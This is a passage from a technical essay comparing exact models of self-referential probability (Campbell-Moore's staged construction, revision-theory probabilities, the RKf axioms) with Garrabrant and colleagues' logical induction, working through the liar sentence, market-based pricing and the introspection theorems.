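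No step reverses an earlier verdict, because having more verdicts at one stage can only produce more at the next. The procedure therefore reaches a fixed point, where another step would change nothing, although this may take infinitely many steps. The procedure builds this fixed point up from nothing, unlike the one in the 2013 proof.

The procedure never accepts or rejects L at any world. It can accept L at a world only after rejecting L at worlds with more than half the weight, and it can reject L only after accepting L at worlds with at least half the weight. At the start it has neither accepted nor rejected L anywhere, so neither condition is ever met.

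The lower end of a sentence's probability range is the weight of the worlds where the procedure accepts it, and the upper end is 1 minus the weight of the worlds where the procedure rejects it. If the procedure accepts or rejects the sentence at every world, the two ends are equal and the sentence has an ordinary probability, as "the ball is blue" does. The range for L is from 0 to 1. In the finished model, any claim of the form Pr('φ') ≥ r that the procedure left open counts as false, so "my probability for L is at least 0.5" and "my probability for L is below 0.5" are both false.

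### Introspection stated with a truth predicate

In the refutation of exact introspection, either Pr('L') ≥ 0.5 or its negation had to hold, and the reasoner had to be certain of whichever did. Campbell-Moore restates the principle as follows:

if True('Pr('φ') ≥ r'), then Pr('Pr('φ') ≥ r') = 1;

if True('¬Pr('φ') ≥ r'), then Pr('¬Pr('φ') ≥ r') = 1.

She takes this strategy from the philosopher Johannes Stern, who holds that we should use a truth predicate, not other predicates alone, to move between a sentence and its name.

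The restated principle holds at a fixed point if, at every world, the reasoner puts all its weight on worlds where it would have the same distribution of weight. The urn meets this condition. If the procedure accepts Pr('φ') ≥ r at some world, that verdict depends only on the distribution of weight there, so the verdict is the same at every world with the same distribution. Those worlds have all the weight, so the reasoner is certain that Pr('φ') ≥ r. The same argument covers rejection. For L with r = 0.5, the procedure neither accepts nor rejects the claim, so neither of the principle's conditions is met and it requires nothing.

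This reasoner knows its definite probabilities with no margin of error. In the blue world, it is certain that its probability for blue is exactly 1/2, whereas the exact reflection principle would guarantee certainty only about open intervals around 1/2. But the reasoner knows nothing about its probability for L, and isn't even certain that it has one near 0.5. The restatement avoids the contradiction by requiring nothing in the cases that cause trouble. This is reasonable if L has no definite probability, but it doesn't help someone who needs a number for L.

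However, some ordinary laws of probability fail. The procedure accepts "φ or ψ" only when it accepts one of the two, so it never accepts "L or not L". Both that tautology and the contradiction "L and not L" get the range from 0 to 1. Another version in Campbell-Moore's thesis instead represents the reasoner's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Each function obeys the usual laws, so it gives "L or not L" probability 1, even if the functions disagree about L.

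Probability ranges can satisfy the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some whole number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. Campbell-Moore points out that the exact 2013 model fails this condition badly. For H, the liar with threshold 1, the model assigns probability 1 to Pr('H') being less than 1, and therefore to Pr('H') being at most 1 − 1/n for some whole number n, but it assigns probability 0 to Pr('H') being at most 1 − 1/n for any particular n. In the staged construction, both ends of the range satisfy the condition as long as the weights at each world also add up correctly over infinite collections of worlds.

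For a small example like the urn, a program could easily carry out the first few steps for sentences about colours. The full construction is much further from being computable than the 2013 model. Its first step gives the correct verdict on every sentence of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define those verdicts, so no program can compute them. Campbell-Moore gives axioms for the construction, and a program could check proofs from them. But her proof that the axioms are complete needs the ω-rule, which allows the conclusion that every number has a property to be drawn from infinitely many premises, one for each number, and a program can't go through them all.

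### Counting how often a sentence holds

Gupta and Belnap's revision theory of truth starts with a guess about which sentences are true and revises it repeatedly. Each new guess consists of the sentences that held under the previous one. The theory doesn't require the liar sentence to reach a stable truth value.

The ordinary liar G is equivalent to ¬True('G'). If the first guess is that no sentence is true, G holds under that guess. The second guess therefore counts G as true, and G fails under it. The third guess therefore doesn't count G as true, so G holds again. The share of stages at which G has held is 1 after one stage, then 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2.

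Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, proposed a theory in which φ and True('φ') always have the same probability, and showed that it can be understood in terms of revision. True('φ') holds at a stage exactly when φ held at the previous stage, so in the long run the two hold equally often. The equality of probabilities alone requires G to have probability 1/2, because G has the same probability as True('G') and is equivalent to the negation of True('G').

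Finite stages aren't always enough. Take the claim that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on forever. If the first guess is that nothing is true, each revision corrects only one more layer of this claim, so the claim is false at every finite stage. Counting finite stages would give it probability 0, although it ought to be true. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, therefore continue the sequence into the transfinite, beginning with stage ω, which comes after all the finite stages. Under a standard rule, the guess at stage ω counts as true the sentences that were true from some finite stage onwards. The claim about "0 = 0" then holds at stage ω and at every later stage.

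Counting the first n stages no longer works in a sequence this long. Instead, Campbell-Moore and colleagues take every finite sample of stages and calculate the share of its stages at which a sentence holds. An ultrafilter then determines which collections of samples count as large. If the samples are split into any collection and the remainder, exactly one of the two counts as large. A sentence has probability r if, for every positive margin, the samples whose share is within that margin of r form a large collection.

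G's probability depends on the ultrafilter. An ultrafilter that favours samples of even-numbered stages, counting from zero, gives G probability 1. Ultrafilters that favour samples made up of long unbroken runs of stages give G probability 1/2 and make Leitgeb's equality hold for every sentence.

Campbell-Moore and colleagues call these semantic probabilities and distinguish them from degrees of belief, although they suggest that a reasoner who knows a sentence's semantic probability should adopt it. Their language has a truth predicate but no symbol for probability, which they leave to future work, so a reasoner using it can't describe its own probabilities. Campbell-Moore's thesis had already extended another of Leitgeb's proposals and explored a version with a probability symbol, Pr, which stands at each stage for the frequencies so far.

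We can follow L through this version, starting with a probability of 0:

| Stage | Pr('L') at this stage | Does L hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1/2 | no |
| 3 | 1/3 | yes |
| 4 | 1/2 | no |
| 5 | 2/5 | yes |
| 6 | 1/2 | no |
| 7 | 3/7 | yes |

L keeps alternating and its frequency approaches 1/2, so the assignment at stage ω gives L probability 0.5. For any positive margin, Pr('L') is within that margin of 0.5 at all but finitely many stages, so the claim that it is that close gets probability 1. Pr('L') is below 0.5 at half the stages, so the claim that it is below 0.5 gets probability 0.5. The 2013 model gives these claims the same probabilities, using nonstandard models where this construction uses stages.

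The same reasoning shows that the assignment at stage ω satisfies the exact reflection principle for every sentence whose frequency converges. Campbell-Moore and colleagues describe a sentence whose frequency doesn't converge. It switches between true and false at stages 3, 9, 27 and so on, so its frequency keeps moving between 1/3 or less and 2/3 or more. We can still choose a generalised limit that gives this sentence a probability, but the reasoner won't be certain that the sentence's probability is close to that number.

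The revision approach keeps the ordinary laws of probability, at least for finite combinations of sentences, but gives up a single correct assignment. Campbell-Moore acknowledges that it is hard to say which stage, if any, is the right one. A simple program could produce the table above by counting, but no program could compute a complete stage, because it includes every truth of arithmetic. Proving that suitable ultrafilters exist also requires the axiom of choice, which doesn't provide a way to construct one.

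### What the basic rules allow

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, start from rules for degrees of belief and ask which principles of self-knowledge can be added. Their basic system, RKf, contains ordinary arithmetic and a theory of the rational numbers. Its probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and obey the usual rules for "not" and "or". A purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it holds. The Necessitation rule gives probability 1 to proved sentences, including sentences about probability.

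RKf is the system in which, as mentioned earlier, a contradiction follows from the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it does also has probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues derive the contradiction using H, which is equivalent to Pr('H') ≠ 1:

1. The system proves "if Pr('H') = 1, then not H". By Necessitation, this conditional has probability 1.
2. So if the claim Pr('H') = 1 has probability 1, "not H" does as well.
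3. Suppose that Pr('H') = 1. By the new axiom, the claim that Pr('H') = 1 has probability 1, so by step 2 "not H" has probability 1. But H and "not H" can't both have probability 1, so Pr('H') ≠ 1.
4. This conclusion is equivalent to H, so the system has proved H. By Necessitation, Pr('H') = 1, which contradicts step 3.

Step 4 applies Necessitation to a result that depends on the principle, so the step works only if the principle is an axiom. The 2013 reasoner has no such axiom but still violates the principle, because it assigns probability 1 to H and probability 0 to the claim that H has probability 1.

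RKf also becomes inconsistent if we add the principle that if a reasoner is not certain of a claim, it is certain that it is not. The same happens if we add the same-time version of van Fraassen's reflection principle, a version he thought was uncontroversial. On this version, the probability of φ, given that φ has probability a, is a. H is false exactly when it has probability 1, so its probability given that it has probability 1 is 0, but the principle requires 1. The reasoner can avoid this only by giving probability 0 to the claim that H has probability 1. Since that claim is equivalent to "not H", H then has probability 1, and Necessitation again produces a contradiction.

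Cieśliński and colleagues show that RKf remains consistent with one principle of this kind added as an axiom: if a reasoner is certain that it is certain of a statement, then it is certain of the statement.

Cieśliński and colleagues also study a stronger system, RKσ, which uses real numbers and includes a version of the Gaifman condition. It is consistent, but it can't be true of the ordinary whole numbers, because for some property it proves that some number has it and also proves, for each particular number, that it doesn't. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend RKf, which has an interpretation in the ordinary whole numbers. They find that interpretation with a revision sequence.

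A program can list all the theorems of RKf. These include general facts about a reasoner's probabilities, such as that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, but they leave most individual values open. An assignment that uses only 0 and 1 can satisfy every axiom and still be badly wrong about its own values. If it gives L probability 0, it also gives probability 1 to the false claim that L's probability is at least 0.5, and if it gives L probability 1, it gives probability 1 to the false claim that L's probability is below 0.5.

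## The bounded view: probabilities as market prices

No program can compute the 2013 assignment, Campbell-Moore's staged construction or a complete stage of a revision sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues instead looked for a standard of good belief that a program can meet, and found one by treating a reasoner's probabilities as market prices.

### Shares, worlds and traders

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives φ probability 0.75 on day n has to buy or sell as many shares in φ as anyone wants that day, at 75 cents each. The prices are rational numbers, and a program computes P_n, the prices for day n.

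New facts come from a theorem prover, which outputs a growing list of sentences. In the standard example, by day n it has output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner should give theorems high probabilities long before the prover outputs them.

The market also needs a rule for what a share is worth when the prover hasn't reached the sentence yet, or never does. The simplest rule would be to pay the holder once the prover outputs the sentence. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out, the price would then be a probability that the sentence is provable. PA can neither prove nor refute some sentences. Under this rule, shares in such a sentence and in its negation would both be worthless, although one of the two is true.

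Garrabrant and colleagues instead work out what shares are worth in each world that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if everything the prover has output by then is true in it. A plausible world can still be mathematically impossible. For example, "every number is even" may be true in it and "7 is even" false, until the prover outputs the theorem that the first implies the second. But exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true in each world, so a share of φ and a share of ¬φ are always worth $1 together, even if the prover never proves or disproves φ.

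A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy lists sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares of each to buy, or to sell if the number is negative. The formulas can use today's prices and all earlier ones, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers that are at least 1.

Traders can profit without predicting anything. For example, a trader can compare the prices of φ and ¬¬φ, then buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price difference. The two shares have the same value in every world, so this trader profits whenever the prices differ, even though it has no information about φ.

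### The logical induction criterion

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover outputs the sentence, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost everything it has paid. If the prover outputs it on day t, those worlds stop being plausible, so the trader's loss never exceeds t/2 dollars. From then on the trader is ahead by 50 cents for every share it has bought, and its profit grows without limit.

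In general, we look at a trader's net worth, meaning its cash plus the value of its shares, on every day and in every world that is plausible on that day. If W(T_i) is the net value in world W of the trader's day-i trade, these figures form the set

{ W(T_1) + ... + W(T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is then:

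*A sequence of prices P_1, P_2, ... is a logical inductor, relative to a given theorem prover, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.*

A trader can exploit a market without buying a provable sentence. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this forever.

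The criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books in two ways. It considers only traders that are efficient programs, and it forbids only unlimited profits made while risking a limited amount. Traders can therefore still make finite profits, and some prices may be unreasonable for a while. Weakening the ban makes the standard achievable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable theorem prover, some program computes a logical inductor.

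### Why traders must bet continuously

A trader's formulas use only continuous operations, so the size of a trade can't jump when a price changes slightly. This rules out strategies like "buy if the price is below 0.5, otherwise sell". The liar sentence shows why this restriction is needed.

Because a program computes the prices, arithmetic can describe them without a new symbol like Pr. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L_n for which PA proves

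L_n ↔ P_n('L_n') < 0.5.

The prover eventually proves or disproves this sentence by running the pricing program and comparing the price with 0.5. Suppose a trader could buy one share in L_n if the price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. Like the bookmaker who bets against a reasoner on L, it would make at least 50 cents at any price.

A continuous trader can only approximate this. For example, it might buy one share at any price up to 0.49, sell one at any price from 0.51, and buy 100 × (0.5 − x) shares at a price x in between, where a negative amount means selling. At exactly 0.5, L_n is false because its price isn't below 0.5, but the trader makes no money because it doesn't trade. A more aggressive trader could switch from buying one share to selling one between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it would still do nothing at 0.5. In general, a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells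 at another must do neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of the traders as reading prices with only finite precision. The exact reflection principle has much the same limitation, since it guarantees certainty only about open intervals.

Continuity alone isn't enough. A trader with time to run the pricing program could work out P_n('L_n') in advance and write "buy one share" or "sell one share" as a fixed order, which counts as continuous because it doesn't depend on the prices. If it placed each new bet only after the prover had settled the previous one, it would never have more than 50 cents at risk and would win at least 50 cents each time. So no logical inductor can compute its prices for the sentences L_n in polynomial time, and the market has to do more computation than any of its traders.

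### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one firm, then sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

To include every efficient trader, the firm pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, it runs the program in each pair for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that pair trades nothing that day.

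The firm gives each trader a budget of b dollars before adding up the trades, because otherwise one trader's endless losses could cancel out another's gains. It scales down any trade that could take the trader more than b dollars into debt in some plausible world. For example, a trader with a budget of $1 that is already down 60 cents in some world has 40 cents left there. If today's trade could lose it another 80 cents in that world, the firm makes only half the trade. The firm permanently stops trading for a trader at that budget if the trader's original, unscaled trades have ever lost b dollars or more in a plausible world.

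The firm runs the kth trader with every whole-dollar budget b at once, starting on day k, and multiplies the trades by 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. Now suppose the kth trader exploits the market. Its losses have a limit, so some budget b never restricts it. The firm's net worth is then at least 2^(−k−b) times the trader's net worth, minus $2, so it also grows without limit. Therefore, if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

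The remaining step is to find prices that stop the firm. Its strategy for day n mentions only a finite number of sentences, say m, and every other sentence gets price 0. A list of m prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube. Consider the map that adjusts each price according to what the firm would do at the current prices:

new price = old price + number of shares the firm buys,

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. As Garrabrant and colleagues admit, it is odd to add a number of shares to a price, but the map is continuous because the firm's strategy is. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point where it is. At such a point, if the firm buys a sentence, its price must already be $1, or the map would raise it. If the firm sells a sentence, its price must already be 0. Neither trade can make money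 in any world.

The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. It can check each list because only the 2^m ways of making the m sentences true or false matter. The search always ends because the firm's gain varies continuously with the prices, so any list close enough to the fixed point meets this bound.

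Suppose the firm consisted only of the trader that buys 100 × (0.5 − x) shares in L_n. On day 10 the trader can gain at most about a tenth of a cent, so the price must be within about 0.00002 of one half.

Over all the days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, so no efficient trader does either.

The search for prices does not use the prover's output, so theorems affect prices only through the traders' budgets. Suppose some traders are buying φ and others are selling it when the prover outputs φ. Worlds in which φ is false are then no longer plausible, so the buyers can keep buying without risk, while each new sale below $1 is a certain loss. Sellers that keep selling below $1 eventually exhaust their budgets. Some of the buyers' smaller budgets may have run out before the proof arrived, but the firm also runs the same traders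 with larger ones. Once the selling stops, only a price close to $1 keeps the firm's gain small enough.

### Brouwer's theorem and Kakutani's

Like the exact view, the bounded view needs a fixed-point theorem. The 2013 proof applies Kakutani's theorem once to obtain a single probability assignment over infinitely many sentences, whereas the algorithm applies Brouwer's theorem every day to a finite list of prices. On day n, the earlier prices are already known and no strategy can depend on later ones, so the only circularity is between that day's prices and trades. The algorithm also needs only an approximate solution, so a search can find one.

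The fixed points also serve different purposes. In the exact model, a fixed point is a probability assignment that describes itself correctly. The market's daily fixed point only ensures that the firm has nothing to gain at those prices. A logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own prices indirectly, through trading on sentences about them. If those sentences stayed mispriced in a way that an efficient program could detect, a trader would exploit the error.

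However, the two methods are more similar than they look. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variation in which a trader offers a range of acceptable trades at each price. Such a trader could buy one share in L_n below 0.5, sell one above 0.5 and accept any trade between the two at exactly 0.5. Its graph would have a vertical drop at 0.5, like the liar's graph in the exact model, and Kakutani's theorem covers such cases. In another variation, traders see only random true-or-false answers instead of prices, and the chance of "true" equals the price. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that something like continuity is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself.

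### The case for replacing the exact model

Nobody seems to have claimed outright that logical inductors make exact models of self-referential probability unnecessary. Garrabrant and colleagues come closest. They expect logical inductors to serve as a "drop-in replacement" for formal models that assume perfect Bayesian reasoning or logical omniscience (knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs). Their examples are game theory, economics and theoretical models of artificial reasoners. They don't single out the 2013 model, but it assumes logical omniscience, so their remark arguably covers it.

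They also call logical induction a first step towards models of agents that must reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction, and say it isn't meant for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no program can carry out but whose basic idea is now common in machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, describes the algorithm as computable but inefficient.

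Still, their theorems support a serious case for replacement, starting with computability. Any AI system will be a program, and no program can be exactly coherent. A logical inductor is also a program, like the systems a designer cares about. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that scientists will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an algorithm known to behave well in principle. PA can also prove a logical inductor's price for any given sentence on any given day by following the computation, whereas the base theory in the 2013 model and its limit-computable version can prove very little about the reasoner's probabilities.

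A logical inductor also handles the liar. As n grows, its prices for the sentences L_n approach 0.5, the probability that the exact model gives L. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* attributes the escape from paradox to letting beliefs be probabilistic, an explanation that applies equally to the 2013 model. If both approaches give the same answer for the liar, a designer might as well use the one that a program can carry out.

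I think the most persuasive part of the case is how much follows from a single criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues review 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner with limited powers of deduction. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books, and proved that ten more follow. The ten include coherence in the limit, introspection and a form of self-trust.

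Most of the proofs show that if the property failed, some trader could exploit the market. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows, and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though PA can't prove that it does so for every n. For each n, the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n is a theorem that is quick to write down but slow to prove. If the day-n price of the nth claim kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, and then buy another the next time the price was low. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than 95 cents at risk. So the prices must approach $1, even if the prover falls further and further behind.

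In the exact view, by contrast, the fixed point was chosen to make self-description accurate. The contrast isn't perfect, because the requirement that traders bet continuously is also meant to deal with the liar. But that requirement is a restriction on the traders, and the introspection theorems still have to be proved from it. Logical inductors don't always grow certain of a true general claim as they see more and more instances of it. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can guarantee this, and the 2013 model fails the closely related Gaifman condition, so this limitation doesn't favour the exact view.

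A supporter of replacement can also answer the argument that an approximation must approximate something. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't mention an ideal reasoner. It requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the sequence of prices, so the bounded theory has its own standard for good prices. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves its result only for a reasoner that is exactly coherent and satisfies the outer reflection principle exactly. No day's prices meet those conditions. This removes one known obstacle to a logical inductor endorsing its own method, but doesn't show that it can.

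The weakest point in this case is probably the step from good results to good explanations. *A Formal Approach* acknowledges that how a logical inductor updates its beliefs isn't very transparent and that a more principled account may exist. In the exact model, a small graph can show why the liar sentence has probability 0.5, while the algorithm reaches that value through a search over prices and many competing programs.

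Researchers who know about logical induction still work with exact fixed points. Kusum cites Garrabrant and colleagues but uses reflective oracles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles, to look for a predictor that can be one of its own hypotheses. A logical inductor can't be one of the traders that define it, because it needs more computation than any of them.

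## What a logical inductor knows about its current probabilities

To replace the exact model, a logical inductor would have to keep its beliefs about its own current probabilities accurate, as the exact reflection principle does for a reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* lists this among the things we want from a good reasoner, and credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with the idea that a reasoner who knows something should also know that she knows it.

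A program computes the inductor's prices, so PA will eventually prove or refute a claim such as "the price of φ on day 50 is above 0.7". Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to say whether the inductor gets this claim right on day 50, because that depends on whether it has learned by then how claims of this kind relate to its prices. Their guarantee is about a whole list of such claims, one for each day.

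### The introspection theorem

Let φ_1, φ_2, ... be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences. It may repeat one sentence forever. For each day n, let a_n and b_n be a lower and an upper bound. The bounds can stay the same or change from day to day, and they can even depend continuously on the prices. Now choose any efficiently computable sequence of positive rational margins δ_n that shrinks to zero. The theorem, called Introspection, is that there are positive errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

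- if a_n + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n − δ_n, then P_n('a_n < P_n('φ_n') < b_n') > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) ≤ a_n − δ_n or P_n(φ_n) ≥ b_n + δ_n, then P_n('a_n < P_n('φ_n') < b_n') < ε_n.

For example, let the bounds be 0.6 and 0.7 and let the margin on day n be 1/n. On day 100 the margin is 0.01. If the price of φ_100 is 0.62, it is inside the bounds by more than the margin, so the inductor must assign a probability near 1 to the statement that the price is between 0.6 and 0.7. If the price is 0.58, it is outside the bounds by more than the margin, so that probability must be near 0. If the price is 0.605, it is within the margin of the lower bound, and the theorem requires nothing. By day 1,000 the margin is 0.001, so the theorem applies to a price of 0.605 too.

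We can choose the margin, which determines which prices the theorem applies to. It can shrink as fast as 2^(−n), or at any other rate that an efficient program can write down. The theorem gives no formula for the error ε_n, which determines how confident the inductor has to be when the theorem applies. On early days ε_n can be greater than 1, in which case the theorem doesn't constrain the inductor's confidence, and it gives no bound on how long this can last.

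A logical inductor never has to be completely certain of its own probabilities, whereas the exact reflection principle requires certainty. The guarantee also doesn't cover patterns that no efficient program can list.

A logical inductor's beliefs on a given day include beliefs about that same day's prices. This is possible because the algorithm searches for all of a day's prices together, so traders can respond to the price of φ_n and the price of the claim about it at the same time. The inductor still needs a number of days to learn the pattern connecting the two prices.

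The theorem prover cannot help on day n, because running the pricing program to confirm that day's price may take far longer than n days.

### How the proof works

A trader's formulas can use today's price of φ_n directly, so the trader doesn't need to run the pricing program. Suppose φ_n keeps trading at about 65 cents, while a share in "the price of φ_n is between 0.6 and 0.7" costs only 50 cents. A trader can use the first price to decide to buy the second share. The prover will eventually confirm the claim, and the trader will gain 50 cents. If the trader can repeat this forever, it exploits the market.

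The trader must bet continuously, however, so it can't use a rule that switches on the moment a price passes 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues use a ramp instead, which they call a continuous threshold indicator. For numbers x and y and a width δ, the indicator for x > y is

- 0 if x ≤ y,
- (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ,
- 1 if x > y + δ.

The indicator for a < x < b is the smaller of the indicators for x > a and x < b. With bounds of 0.6 and 0.7 and a width of 0.01, it is 0 at a price of 0.6, one half at 0.605 and 1 from 0.61 to 0.69. It can be less than 1 when the price is within the bounds, but it is always 0 when the price is outside them.

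The other tool is the theorem Affine Provability Induction. As we saw, if an efficient program can list some theorems, their prices approach $1 before the prover reaches them. Affine Provability Induction extends this to bundles of cash and shares, where negative amounts represent debts and sales. The amounts can depend continuously on the prices, but their total size must stay below some fixed limit. Call a world consistent if it remains plausible however long the prover runs. If the bundle for each day n is worth at least c dollars in every consistent world, then its price on day n is at least c dollars, minus an error that shrinks to zero. The same is true with "at most" or "exactly" in place of "at least".

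If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor may have no idea which of the three the program will output on input n. But exactly one of the three claims about the output is true, so a bundle with one share in each is worth exactly $1, and the three prices must add up to nearly $1. If they kept adding up to $1.05, a trader could sell one share in each, wait until the prover had shown that exactly one pays out, and keep the extra 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe groups of seven claims of which exactly three are true. The inductor learns to make the seven prices add up to about $3, even if it can't tell which three are true.

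The proof of Introspection applies this to one well-chosen bundle. Let ψ_n be the claim that P_n('φ_n') is between a_n and b_n, let I_n be the indicator for this with width δ_n, and let W(ψ_n) be 1 if ψ_n is true in world W and 0 otherwise. In every consistent world,

I_n × (1 − W(ψ_n)) = 0.

If I_n is positive, the price is between the bounds. PA can then prove ψ_n from the computation of the pricing program, so ψ_n is true in every consistent world and the second factor is 0. Otherwise the first factor is 0.

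The left-hand side is the value of a bundle with I_n dollars in cash and I_n shares of ψ_n sold. Since this bundle is worth exactly nothing in every consistent world, its price must approach zero:

I_n × (1 − P_n(ψ_n)) → 0.

On any day when the price of φ_n is inside the bounds by more than the margin, I_n is 1, so the product equals 1 − P_n(ψ_n). Garrabrant and colleagues define ε_n as this product plus 1/n, which they add only to keep ε_n positive. This proves the first half of the theorem.

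The second half uses indicators for the price being below a_n or above b_n. If either is positive, ψ_n is false in every consistent world W, so the product of W(ψ_n) and the sum of the two indicators is always 0. The same theorem then shows that P_n(ψ_n) approaches 0 on the days when the price is outside the bounds by at least the margin. In the exact model, this half follows from coherence. It needs a separate proof here because a logical inductor's prices on a given day needn't be coherent.

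### A liar with a threshold of 80%

Introspection might seem to give the inductor enough self-knowledge to recreate the liar's contradiction. The earlier liars L_n had a threshold of 0.5, but for any rational p strictly between 0 and 1 there are similar sentences for which PA proves

L_n ↔ P_n('L_n') < p.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of L_n approaches p as n grows, a result they call Paradox Resistance. The proof needs only the indicator and Affine Provability Induction.

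Suppose first that the price falls below p by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days. Let J_n be the indicator for P_n(L_n) < p, with width 1/n. Whenever J_n is positive, L_n is true, so J_n × (1 − W(L_n)) is 0 in every consistent world, and J_n × (1 − P_n(L_n)) must therefore approach 0. But once 1/n is small enough, J_n equals 1 on all those days, so the product is more than 1 − p on each of them and can't approach 0.

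Now suppose the price exceeds p by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days. We use an indicator for P_n(L_n) > p. L_n is false whenever the indicator is positive, so the indicator times W(L_n) is always 0. The indicator times the price should therefore approach 0, but it is more than p on those days.

If p = 0.8, then at a price of 0.7999 the sentence is true and a buyer gains just over 20 cents per share. At 0.8001 it is false and a seller gains just over 80 cents. As with the threshold of 0.5, continuity stops traders from exploiting this once the price is close enough to the threshold.

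Suppose the inductor's price for L_1000 on day 1,000 is 0.7999. L_1000 is then true. Since it is provably equivalent to "my price for this sentence is below 0.8", the inductor will also assign a probability of only about 0.8 to this true claim about its own price. Exact introspection would require a probability of 1. With a margin of 1/1,000, the theorem requires nothing here, because 0.7999 is only 0.0001 below the bound. But once the inductor has learned the pattern, it will be nearly certain that the price is between 0.79 and 0.81.

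The liar sentence in the 2013 model also has a probability equal to its threshold, but the uncertainty there is about an infinitesimal difference, while the inductor's is about an ordinary one. The inductor can't resolve this uncertainty on day 1,000, though anyone with enough computing power to calculate P_1000('L_1000') to four decimal places could. The inductor will resolve it on some later day, when the price of L_1000 will move close to $1.

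Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim about 10 a.m. tomorrow, imagining that a friend will measure your confidence with a high-precision brain scanner. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below 80%.

### How often the liars are true

Another of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems, Recurring Unbiasedness, partly answers whether about 80% of these sentences, each priced at about 0.8, are true. It covers any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that PA can prove or refute. The theorem compares the average price of the first n sentences, each priced on its own day, with the fraction of them that are true. As n grows, the difference between the two comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if it converges, it converges to zero. Since the liars' average price approaches 0.8, the fraction of them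 that are true must come arbitrarily close to 0.8 again and again.

The fraction of true sentences doesn't have to stay near their price, as an example without self-reference shows. Take groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences. Each group has its own very distant digit of π, and every sentence in the group is equivalent to the claim that this digit is even. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, 50% is the right price for each sentence. But each group is about nine times as large as all the earlier groups combined, so the overall fraction of true sentences keeps swinging. The theorem leaves open whether the fraction of true liar sentences also swings.

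The fraction does converge if we count only days that are far enough apart. By a related theorem, Unbiasedness From Feedback, the difference goes to zero when there is time to determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up. For the liars, this means waiting after each selected day until a program has had time to compute that day's price. Among liars selected this way, the fraction of true ones approaches 0.8.

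The inductor therefore can't price every liar at exactly 0.8. They would all be false, because none of their prices would be below 0.8, and a trader that sold one share on each of these widely spaced days would gain 80 cents every time.

Recurring Unbiasedness also gives a tighter bound on the price than Paradox Resistance does, because its averages can use weights that depend continuously on the prices. Suppose that on infinitely many days the price of L_n were below 0.8 by more than 2^(−n). We could weight the days with an indicator of that width, so that only days with a price below 0.8 count. Every liar is true on those days and its price is too low by more than 0.2, so the weighted average difference could never come close to zero, which contradicts Recurring Unbiasedness. An indicator for prices above 0.8 rules out the opposite case, since every liar is false on those days and its price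 is too high by more than 0.8. So from some day onwards, the price of L_n is within 2^(−n) of 0.8, and the same argument works for any margin that an efficient program can compute. A price of 0.7999 can therefore occur only finitely many times, although we can't tell when the last time will be.

### Expecting one's own probability

When a price is near 0.8, a tiny change in it can switch the answer to "Is the price below 0.8?" from yes to no. We could instead ask the inductor to estimate the price.

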